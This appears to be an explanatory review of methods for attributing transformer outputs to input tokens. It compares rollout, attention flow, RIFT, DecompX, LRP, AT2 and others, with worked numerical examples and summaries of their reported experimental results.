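Suppose every link had the same weight $c$. Rollout would then give token $s$ a score of $c^L N(s,t)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $N(s,t)$ is the number of routes from $s$ to $t$. Attention flow would give it $c\,(t - s + 1)$. Both scores grow with the token's distance from the output, even though all the links are equally strong. Real attention weights vary, and most routes contribute almost nothing, but there are so many that their sum can still outweigh one strong route from a later token.

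There is a more specific reason for attention flow. All flow from token $s$ must enter the output position through the last layer, so it cannot exceed the sum of the last layer's link weights over positions $s$ to $t$. In one of the models Jin and colleagues tested, the flow equalled this limit exactly. A token's score in that model is the total weight on the token and everything after it, so earlier tokens never score lower than later ones, whatever the text contains.

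The bias toward early tokens was measured in models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from first to last. Rollout also tended to rank early tokens first, as its correlation with nearness to the answer was between −0.91 and −0.54, depending on the set of prompts.

### The path of least resistance

RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers) is an alternative that scores each token by its single best route. Jin and colleagues treat the model as an electrical network in which a link of weight $w$ has resistance $1/w$. Resistances along a route add up, and the score is the inverse of the smallest total:

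$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{\text{routes from } s \text{ to } t}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{w_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

where $w_\ell$ is the weight of the link that the route uses in layer $\ell$. The weights are the same entries of $W_\ell$ that rollout multiplies. A link of weight 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so one very weak link is enough to rule a route out.

Checking $10^{27}$ routes one at a time is impossible, but dynamic programming finds the best one by solving the problem a layer at a time. Let $B_\ell(i)$ be the smallest resistance between position $i$ after layer $\ell$ and the output. At the top, $B_L(t) = 0$, and every other position has infinite resistance. Then, going down,

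$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\Big[\frac{1}{W_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\Big]$$

Whatever the first step of a route, the rest should be the best route from there, so the calculation only needs to keep the best value for each position. When it reaches the bottom, it gives the scores of all tokens at once, with $1/B_0(s)$ as the score of token $s$.

In the three-token example, the first step down to the middle positions has resistances of $1/0.1 = 10$, $10$ and $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The paths to token 1 have total resistances of $1 + 10 = 11$, $4 + 10 = 14$ and $10 + 1.25 = 11.25$, so the lowest is 11. For token 2 the totals are 11.33 and 11.25, so the lowest is 11.25. For token 3 the total is 2.5.

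| Token | Rollout | Attention flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.3 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.2 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.8 | 0.400 |

RIFT scores the first two tokens almost equally. The small difference remains because token 1 can attend only to itself, which makes its residual link slightly stronger.

### Testing the path score by replacement

Jin and colleagues originally expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over all routes at once, to predict influence. In an exploratory phase, it turned out to be another measure of position, while the single best route predicted influence well. That result could have been due to chance in one set of prompts, so they then tested RIFT on new prompts with a rule they had fixed before computing any results. RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and nearness to the answer in every dataset, with a 95% interval for the difference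 above zero.

The experiments used nine datasets of 64 prompts each (576 in total) and four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were artificial. Some listed records such as "river: M" among irrelevant prose and asked for the letter paired with a given key. Others required two lookups in a row, or gave a key two conflicting letters and asked for the first. The remaining 128 prompts were questions from the SQuAD collection about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer was a single word in the paragraph.

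In each prompt, the researchers picked 12 words and replaced each with another of the same kind, such as swapping one unused letter for another. For the artificial tasks, they recorded how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the correct letter and for a letter that was not an option. For the Wikipedia questions, they recorded the change in the answer's log-probability. They did this twice per word, with different replacements, and measured the word's influence as the average size of the two changes. The table gives the average rank correlation with that measure.

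| Task | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Nearness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two lookups | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

RIFT won all 27 planned comparisons, by margins of 0.23 to 0.88. Its correlation in individual datasets ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. The measure itself is noisy, since two different replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71, so RIFT's results are better than these correlations may suggest. Nearness did well on the two-lookup prompts only because the relevant records came right before the question.

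Much of RIFT's correlation comes from separating the relevant record from everything else. On the artificial tasks, a rule that was given the relevant record and scored all its words equally would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though the effects there are small and noisy. A user who wants to know where an answer came from mostly needs to find the right record. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts, while none of the three baselines did so in more than 13 of 64 with either model.

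It is less clear whether the electrical analogy matters. The widest path, which scores a route by its weakest link, tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets and was close behind in the rest. Even the highest attention weight that the answer position gives a token in any layer, averaged over heads, came within 0.05 of RIFT in three datasets. Jin and colleagues added these comparisons afterwards. For the token that held the answer, the best route nearly always had a single jump. The information stayed at its own position for many layers, then moved straight to the answer position and stayed there. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, the jump on the artificial tasks usually came at layer 20 of 28. The researchers have not intervened on those models to check whether they read the answer at that layer.

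Nobody knows why RIFT works so well. If attention weights were all that mattered, a token's influence would be the sum over all its routes, which is what rollout computes. Jin and colleagues suggest that content travels along a few strong routes and that the many weak ones contribute only a position effect, but they call this a hypothesis. Another possible reason is that rollout treats every route as a positive amount, while in the real model each route carries a vector, and thousands of small vectors pointing in different directions could largely cancel.

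The test covered only prompts of up to 307 tokens, single-token answers, and models that are small by current standards. Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with standard rollout and flow, without the position correction that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended, so a corrected version might do considerably better than the table suggests. RIFT scores are also never negative, so a word that made the answer less likely can get a high score.

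RIFT takes a few milliseconds per prompt on a single processor thread, while replacing every token took 4 to 11 seconds. But RIFT needs the attention weights of every layer, and the fast attention programs that most systems use don't return them.

### Better weights for the links

RIFT keeps rollout's assumption that the residual connection and the attention step contribute equally. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (Silva, de Domenico et al., 2024) measured the vectors from each and found that the residual one is typically about 100 times as long. The paper also tested prompts that began with an instruction, followed by more and more text. As the text grew, the model became less likely to follow the instruction, but rollout's score for it went up.

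Their replacement, which they named Influence, weights the two parts by length. If $E$ is a position's vector before the attention step and $U$ is what attention adds, the new score is

$$I_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lVert E \rVert\, I(E) + \lVert U \rVert\, I(U)}{\lVert E \rVert + \lVert U \rVert}$$

where $I(U)$ is the average of the scores at the positions that supplied $U$, weighted by attention. With a ratio of 100 to 1 throughout, the three-token example gives 0.00396 for token 1 and 0.00394 for token 2, so most of the difference between them disappears.

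Each jump between positions now reduces a route's weight by a factor of about 100, which makes routes with two or more jumps negligible. Every earlier token has one single-jump route per layer, however far back it is. A realistic weight for the residual connection should therefore remove much of the position bias while still summing over routes. Silva and colleagues report that Influence rises and falls with the model's chance of following an instruction or retrieving a planted fact. This is a comparison between prompts, so it does not establish that the measure correctly ranks the sources within one prompt. The ratio of lengths may also give the residual connection too much weight, since a few very large dimensions can make up much of a hidden state's length.

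ALTI replaces all the weights with its own scores, which compare each token's vector with the layer's output. Ferrando and colleagues put these scores into a matrix for each layer and multiply the matrices as rollout does. The scores include the residual vector's contribution, so ALTI doesn't need to assume that it supplies half. Plain rollout did much worse when they removed the highest-scoring words from IMDB film reviews and measured how far BERT's probability for its original prediction fell. The average fall was 0.09 with rollout and 0.308 with ALTI. On single sentences from reviews, the figures were 0.074 and 0.317.

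Those results show that the layer scores matter, but they come from models without a causal mask. Every token in these models has the same number of routes to the output, so the imbalance between early and late tokens did not arise. In models with a mask, better link weights don't always help. Jin and colleagues tried RIFT with link weights that account for the length of the value vectors, and it worked about as well as before on the artificial tasks and slightly worse on the Wikipedia questions.

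### Carrying vectors instead of shares

Every method so far reduces a token's contribution to one number per layer, which loses information. Suppose tokens A and B add (3, 0) and (0, 3) to the state at some position, and the next layer passes on only the first coordinate. Everything it passes on then comes from A, but a method that recorded only that each token contributed half will still credit them equally.

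Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. They split each hidden state into one part per input token and send the parts through the network separately:

$$x_i = \sum_{k} x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of position $i$'s state that comes from input token $k$. Attention and normalisation can process each part separately as long as the attention weights and the standard deviation keep their values from the original run.

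The feed-forward layer is harder to decompose because the function between its two matrices is not linear. For each entry, DecompX replaces this function with a straight line through zero. If the entry's input is $z$ and the function returns $f(z)$, the line's slope is $f(z)/z$. DecompX multiplies each token's part of $z$ by that slope, so the parts still add up to $f(z)$.

However, the result may not match the effect of deleting a token. Suppose an entry leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns 0 for negative ones, and it receives 2 from one token and −3 from another. The sum is −1, so the output and the slope are both 0, and neither token gets any credit. Deleting the second token would raise the output to 2.

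DecompX continues the decomposition through the final classifier, so each token gets a score for each possible class. A positive score means the token counted towards the class, and a negative score means the token counted against it. ALTI and rollout cannot distinguish between the two.

Modarressi and colleagues tested BERT by masking a growing share of the highest-scoring tokens and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. On sentences from film reviews, the average fall was 0.627 for DecompX and 0.416 for ALTI. On three other tasks, including detecting hate speech, it ranged from 0.453 to 0.703 for DecompX and from 0.355 to 0.515 for ALTI. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX's results more than leaving out the feed-forward layers. This fits the objection that a measure of a token's effect on a hidden state need not reflect its effect on the answer. Passing vectors between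 layers also helped on its own, since a version of DecompX without the classifier, feed-forward layers and bias terms still beat rollout over vector lengths.

These differences are large, but they come from BERT and RoBERTa models that classify short English texts. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test even GPT-2. One difficulty is that the method stores a separate vector for every input token at every position, so storage grows with the square of the text's length. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it gives a word no credit for affecting the answer by changing where later heads attend.

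### Keeping only the strongest connections

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's layer score for a different purpose, to map which parts of the model were involved in a prediction. Their method starts at the final state and examines everything that fed into it (each head's contribution from each position, the feed-forward layer and the residual connection). It keeps the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, then repeats the step for every state it has kept until it reaches the input.

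Ferrando and Voita compared the map with circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 by activation patching, including one for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For this task, the map consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, plus several that took part in nearly every prediction. These general-purpose heads dropped out when they subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The comparison also indicated that some heads in the known circuit are not specific to the task, because heads that attend to the previous token matter for both kinds of sentence. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both information flow routes and activation patching to study multilingual models, also notes that information flow routes find larger and more generic circuits.

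Mapping 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method, and doesn't require a carefully matched pair of sentences. But the evidence for the maps is that they agree with circuits found earlier, whereas patching tests what a component does by changing it. The threshold also applies to each step separately, so a connection that supplies 5% of a state that supplies 5% of the next stays on the map, though it accounts for only 0.25% of the result. If 50 connections each supply 2% of a state, the threshold removes all of them.

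MACS (Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score), the method with which Lan and colleagues located answers in passages far better than rollout did, doesn't follow routes at all. It considers only the direct attention from the current output position to each input token. If $m_{\ell,j}$ is the highest weight that any head in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$, the score is essentially

$$C_j = \prod_{\ell} \big(0.2 + 0.8\, m_{\ell,j}\big)$$

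The 0.2 keeps a token's score from dropping to zero when a single layer gives it no attention. Without it, accuracy at locating the answer fell from 0.601 to 0.546. Averaging over heads instead of taking the highest weight also lowered accuracy, to 0.570.

MACS gives higher scores to tokens that receive some attention in every layer. In a model with 32 layers, a token with a weight of 0.02 in each layer scores about four times as high as one with a weight of 0.5 in a single layer and none elsewhere. RIFT's best routes resemble the second case, but no test has compared the two methods. On the test that removes tokens in order of their scores, MACS was about as good as AttnLRP, which sends relevance scores backwards through the network and uses more computing resources.

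Summing over all routes reduces accuracy and also uses more memory. In Lan and colleagues' tests on long news articles, MACS increased memory use by 11%, while rollout increased it by 62% and ran out of memory on some of the longer articles.

### Influence through text the model has already written

A model that reasons before it answers may use the prompt mainly in its first few sentences and then work from those. In the earlier example of the man born in 1990, the passage influences "He is 34 years old" through the preceding sentence. A method that scores only the prompt's direct effect will miss this influence.

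MACS handles the problem crudely, by evenly spreading the attention that went to earlier parts of the output over all the input tokens. An even spread can't show which source the earlier text came from, and leaving this step out lowered accuracy only from 0.601 to 0.600.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) treats the output as a network. Its framework, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), applies any existing attribution method to each generated sentence, with the prompt and the earlier output as sources. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the scores for each generated sentence sum to 1. These scores form a matrix $A$, with one row for each sentence and zeros in the rows for the prompt.

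In the birth-year example, suppose the prompt has one sentence giving the year of birth and another giving today's date, with the following scores.

| Generated sentence | Birth year (prompt) | Today's date (prompt) | "He was born in 1990." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990." | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| "He is 34 years old." | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Judged by direct scores alone, the date matters three times as much as the birth year for the second sentence. CAGE adds what arrived through the first sentence. The birth year then gets $0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.77$, and the date gets $0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.23$. For longer outputs, the total over chains of any length is

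$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because each sentence can depend only on earlier ones. It uses the same idea as rollout, with sentences in place of layers.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods, including sentence deletion and attention weights multiplied by gradients. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of task: repeating facts from a list, solving arithmetic problems step by step, and answering questions that require several facts. They blanked out the prompt's sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output. They treated a faster fall as a sign of more faithful attribution. Adding CAGE improved the result in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average in each group of tests.

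Some of those improvements are tiny. For one method on the list of facts, the area under the probability curve fell from 0.185 to 0.184. The gains were larger where the base method was sentence deletion and the task took several steps, which is where indirect influence should matter most. For example, the area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the multi-fact questions.

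The paper's abstract reports a higher average gain in faithfulness, up to 40%, but that figure comes from a different test. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and checked whether each original sentence got close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The test assumes that the model relied about equally on all the original sentences, but nobody measured whether it did.

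Scaling every row to sum to 1 keeps the totals from growing out of control, and it made the results more faithful in most of Walker and Ewetz's comparisons. But it also hides cases where the prompt hardly mattered. If deleting one prompt sentence lowers a statement's log-probability by only 0.02 and deleting another lowers it by only 0.01, the model had probably learned the fact in training. CAGE scales these drops to 0.67 and 0.33, the same scores it would give drops of 2 and 1, and then passes them on to every later sentence that depends on the statement.

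## Attention combined with gradients, relevance propagation and learned weights

Attention weights alone can't show why a model wrote one token and not another, because the model computes them before it chooses a token. When Phi-3.5-mini is about to write "21" in the football answer, it presumably also gives some probability to "27", and the attention weights at that position are the same whichever number it picks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", and so would probably attend to words relevant to either.

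DecompX avoids this by keeping a separate vector for every input token up to the final classifier, which takes a lot of memory. Other methods keep the attention weights and add information about the output from derivatives, from a backward pass that divides up the output's score, or from the measured effects of deletion.

### Multiplying attention by a gradient

The gradient of an output's score with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the score changes when that weight changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every attention weight in every head. A negative gradient means that slightly increasing the weight would lower the score.

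The earlier film-review classifier has one head, and its score for "positive" is $f = \sum_t a_t y_t$. We define its score for "negative" as $-f$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the weight $a_t$ is the token's value $y_t$.

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient for "positive" | Weight times gradient, "positive" | Weight times gradient, "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
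| B | 0.2 | 7 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| C | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Attention ranks A first for both classes, while the products rank B first for "positive" and C first for "negative". The products still differ from the effects of removal, since removing A leaves the score unchanged but A's product is 1.2. The gradient describes what happens if one weight changes and the others stay fixed, but a softmax can't change one weight alone.

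Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, turned these products into a rule for whole networks. For ordinary self-attention, each layer contributes

$$\bar A = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A\,R$$

Here $\nabla A$ contains the gradients of the chosen output, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative entries with 0. The matrix $R$ starts as the identity matrix and changes once per layer, from the first layer to the last. Its row for the output position then contains a score for every input token.

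This resembles rollout, with the identity matrix again representing the residual connection, but a head counts for more if the output is sensitive to it. Chefer and colleagues chose gradients partly because heads differ in importance, so a plain average over them distorts the result.

For a model that writes text, the calculation has to be repeated for every output token. *DEX-AR* (2026), which uses the rule as a baseline for models that read images and write text, adds up the resulting maps. It also sums the heads before removing negative entries, which can change the result. If one head's product is 0.3 and another's is −0.3, Chefer and colleagues' version averages 0.3 and 0 to get 0.15, while the *DEX-AR* version gets 0.

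The scores are hard to interpret once several layers are involved. For a route with two jumps between positions, the rule multiplies two gradients, and the gradient for the lower jump already includes the effect of the higher layers. The rule therefore counts the higher layers twice. Doubling all the model's output scores would double the scores of one-jump routes and quadruple those of two-jump routes, even though the ranking of the outputs would stay the same. The rule is thus a heuristic, and only tests can show how well it works.

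### Generalized attention flow

Attention flow uses attention weights as link capacities. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) replaces these weights with the matrix $\bar A$ above, so that a link's capacity depends on the output. It also computes the flow for all tokens at once instead of one at a time.

Solving for all tokens together creates a difficulty, because the best solution is often not unique. Suppose a position can pass on at most 0.2, and two tokens can each send it up to 0.2. The maximum flow is 0.2, but all of it could come from either token, or they could share it in any proportion. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht settle the matter by adding a penalty:

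$$\min_f\ -F - \mu \sum_e \big[\ln f_e + \ln (u_e - f_e)\big]$$

where $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow through link $e$, $u_e$ is the link's capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms become very negative when a link is empty or full, so the solution avoids both extremes. There is then exactly one best flow, and in the example each token supplies about 0.1.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but this follows from how they define the game. The payoff for a group of tokens is the sum of those tokens' flows in the solution. When a group's payoff is a sum of fixed amounts, each player's Shapley value is its own amount, whatever the amounts are. The theorem therefore doesn't connect the scores to what the model would do without a token.

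The experiments used text classifiers without a causal mask. They masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens in order of their scores and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability.

| Dataset | Rollout | Attention flow | Flow with weight times gradient | Best method from other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
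| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

The most useful comparison here is between the two kinds of flow, because it tests what gradients add to attention. Adding gradients improved results on all five datasets. Flow with gradients had a large advantage over the best competing method only on IMDB, and on Yelp a form of relevance propagation did better. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews explain the Yelp result, but Amazon reviews probably contain plenty of both too.

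Jin and colleagues found that attention flow in language models with a causal mask ranks tokens almost purely by position. Nobody seems to have tested whether gradients fix this. Attention flow also takes longer to compute as the number of tokens grows, and flow problems are hard to parallelize.

### When the gradient is zero

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ completely from the effect of deleting a source if the output has saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to further increases. Suppose an output equals $2a$, up to a maximum of 1, where $a$ is the attention weight on some token. When the weight is 0.9, changing it slightly does not affect the output, so the gradient is 0. But setting the weight to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

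Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over the whole range. Their method applies integrated gradients, an existing technique for input features, to the attention weights of one layer:

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output as a function of the layer's attention weights, $A_h$ is the matrix for head $h$, and $\alpha$ scales all the weights in the layer from zero to their actual values. In practice, the method averages the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points. In the example, the gradient is 2 at the first 11 points and 0 at the other nine, so the score is $0.9 \times 2 \times 11/20 = 0.99$. The exact integral gives 1, which is the full effect of removing the weight.

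The scores for all weights in a layer add up to the difference between the model's output with that layer's attention and without it. The state without attention may not be a sensible starting point. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that such methods assume a neutral reference state, although residual paths and other heads usually remain active. The scaled layer's weights also no longer add up to 1, so the integral passes through states that never occur in normal use.

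In one example from Hao and colleagues, BERT judges whether two sentences contradict each other. One head gives a lot of attention to the separator token, but those attention weights get very low attribution scores. The highest scores go to connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

Hao and colleagues also used the scores to decide which heads to remove. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, BERT kept about 60% accuracy with only a tenth of its heads. Choosing the heads with a measure based on the gradient at a single point gave about 40%, not far above guessing. They also took word patterns with high scores and inserted them into other examples. On pairs where one sentence follows from the other, a single pattern lowered BERT's accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8%. The patterns clearly had a strong effect on the model, though inserting words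 isn't the same as removing them from the text where they were found.

### Second derivatives in HETA

HETA is a more elaborate response to saturation. Pramanik and colleagues argue that where the slope is zero, a method should look at the curvature, meaning how the slope itself changes. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,\big(\beta\, S_i + \gamma\, I_i\big)$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.5. $M_i$ is the token's share in a rollout that also takes account of the length of its value vectors. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the output's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, using second derivatives. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution over possible next tokens changes when the method masks the token.

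The curvature term helps where the slope is zero but the function still curves. For example, $1 - x^2$ has a slope of 0 at $x = 0$, but its second derivative is −2, which correctly indicates that moving away lowers the output. The term does not help with saturation, where the function is flat around the point. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate saturation with a unit that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the slope and second derivative are both 0, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. Integrated gradients can also miss this effect if the path from the starting point never leaves the flat region.

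A confident answer causes the same problem. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives "21" a probability of 0.999, and that deleting a sentence would lower the log-odds by 9, to a probability of 0.11. The leave-one-out score is about 2.2. An estimate from the slope gives 0.009, and adding the curvature raises it only to 0.05. (If every token's gradient shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of tokens survives. Saturation inside the network is worse, because it can affect some tokens and not others.)

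Second derivatives can also capture interactions between tokens, such as when two facts matter only together. But HETA's practical estimate of $S_i$ uses only the second derivatives within a token's own embedding, so it omits those interactions.

HETA did far better than nine other methods in Pramanik and colleagues' tests. One measure, Soft-NC, perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores and measures how much the output distribution shifts. On a dataset about long-range connections between words, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the next best method scored 2.05. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, HETA scored 9.9 and the next best method scored 1.55.

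$I_i$, which comes from masking each token, may account for a third of the explanation. A method that already uses masking results should do well on a similar test, but the user could then use the leave-one-out scores directly. The divergence also covers all possible next tokens, so a word that made "21" less likely gets a positive score for "21".

Other numbers in the paper are hard to accept as printed. Pramanik and colleagues also tested whether the scores fall on the half of a paragraph that contains the answer, by subtracting the total score on the irrelevant half from the total on the relevant evidence. The scores add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, yet HETA's reported results range from 4.25 to 5.10. The paper also gives the same running time, 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

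Pramanik and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn to see what it contributes. In one test, they copied value vectors from a text with the right evidence into a text without it, and checked whether any of the five highest-scoring tokens belonged to the evidence. At least one did in 86% of examples with the full method, 77% without the curvature term (the second derivatives), 73% without masking and 70% without the rollout term. If these figures are right, the curvature term helps, but less than the other two parts.

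### Dividing up the output's score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the output to be explained and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then divides those shares among the inputs of the layer below, and so on down to the tokens. The total, called relevance, should stay the same at every step. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$, the rule is

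$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$. Each input gets a share in proportion to what it added. If two inputs add 6 and 4 to an output of 10, and the layer above assigned that output a relevance of 5, the inputs get 3 and 2. (Implementations add a small number to the denominator, in case positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.)

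If the whole model is a single linear layer, the output's relevance is its score of 10, so the inputs get 6 and 4. Setting either input to zero would lower the output by exactly that input's relevance. In this simple case, LRP gives the leave-one-out scores without any deletions.

An attention head is not linear, because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors and both depend on the input. Researchers disagree about how to divide the relevance between the weights and the vectors. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. In the film-review classifier, the tokens' value vectors would then receive relevance scores of 1.2, 1.4 and −0.6, the same as weight times gradient.

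AttnLRP (2024) sends half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The half sent to the weights continues backwards through the softmax to the queries and keys. The AttnLRP paper criticises CP-LRP for ignoring this path. The criticism is reasonable, because a word like "shortest" in the football question may affect the answer mainly through it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to AttnLRP. One is that splitting relevance equally between two factors makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the relevance to split in $2 \times 3 \times 4$ is 24. If a program first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and splits the other 12 between the 2 and the 3, which get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. Both orders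 compute the same function, and setting any of the numbers to zero has the same effect in either order.

You et al. trained a small attention network without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits, and carried out its multiplications in two different orders. The two versions always gave the same output, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither set of scores correlated much with the effects of deleting pixels (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with the deletion effects was −0.37, so consistency doesn't make a method faithful. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this reordering.

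The other objection is to how AttnLRP handles the softmax. It uses a linear approximation around the current scores, which can be poor for a change as large as removing a token. When all the scores are equal, the softmax gives every token equal weight by default, but LRP may still spread relevance over all the tokens as if the equal weights were evidence.

You et al. compared both methods on BERT classifiers for single sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's score, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively. The removal gap in the table is how much higher the model's output stays when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first than when the highest-scoring ones are.

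| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Ignoring the softmax more than doubled LRP's agreement with leave-one-out on single sentences but made almost no difference on whole IMDB reviews. Both versions of LRP had about twice the removal gap of leave-one-out on IMDB, which casts doubt on leave-one-out as the standard there. A long review usually expresses the same opinion in many words, so removing one of them changes little. The low correlations on IMDB may therefore be due more to the limitations of leave-one-out than to those of LRP.

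You et al. also treated attention as constant in some layers and used AttnLRP's softmax rule in the rest. On SST, treating it as constant in the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than doing so in every layer. Treating it as constant in the first six raised the correlation only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well, because treating attention as constant in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while doing so in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

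For now, treating attention as constant looks like the better choice for a classifier like BERT on short texts. Assuming the same for a language model that answers questions would be risky, because its attention to the right part of a document has to depend on the question.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Gradients and relevance propagation derive a head's importance from the network's own calculations, separately for each output. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead learns it from experiments. It gives every head one coefficient, and the score of source $s_i$ is

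$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

$\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the output. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the weight given to that head. If all coefficients are equal, the result is averaged attention.

Suppose there are only two heads. One gives 0.1 of its attention to the fourth sentence of the football report and 0.6 to the fifth, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.1. The averages are 0.40 and 0.35, so the fourth sentence ranks higher. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 2 and 0.1 for the two heads, the scores are 0.27 and 1.21, and the fifth sentence ranks higher.

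To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model respond to 2,000 examples from a dataset. For each example, they masked a random set of input tokens 32 times, half of the tokens on average, and recorded the probability of the original response each time. Masking a token prevented every head from attending to it. As with ContextCite, the prediction for each run is the sum of the scores of the remaining sources. They trained the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the logits of the measured probabilities.

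Training AT2 therefore takes 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for each new response, so AT2 takes fewer runs in total after about 2,000 responses. Once trained, AT2 needs no deletions to attribute a new response. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, each attribution took less than half as long as one forward pass of the model and an eighth as long as a backward pass, which gradient methods require. The attribution time includes recomputing the attention weights.

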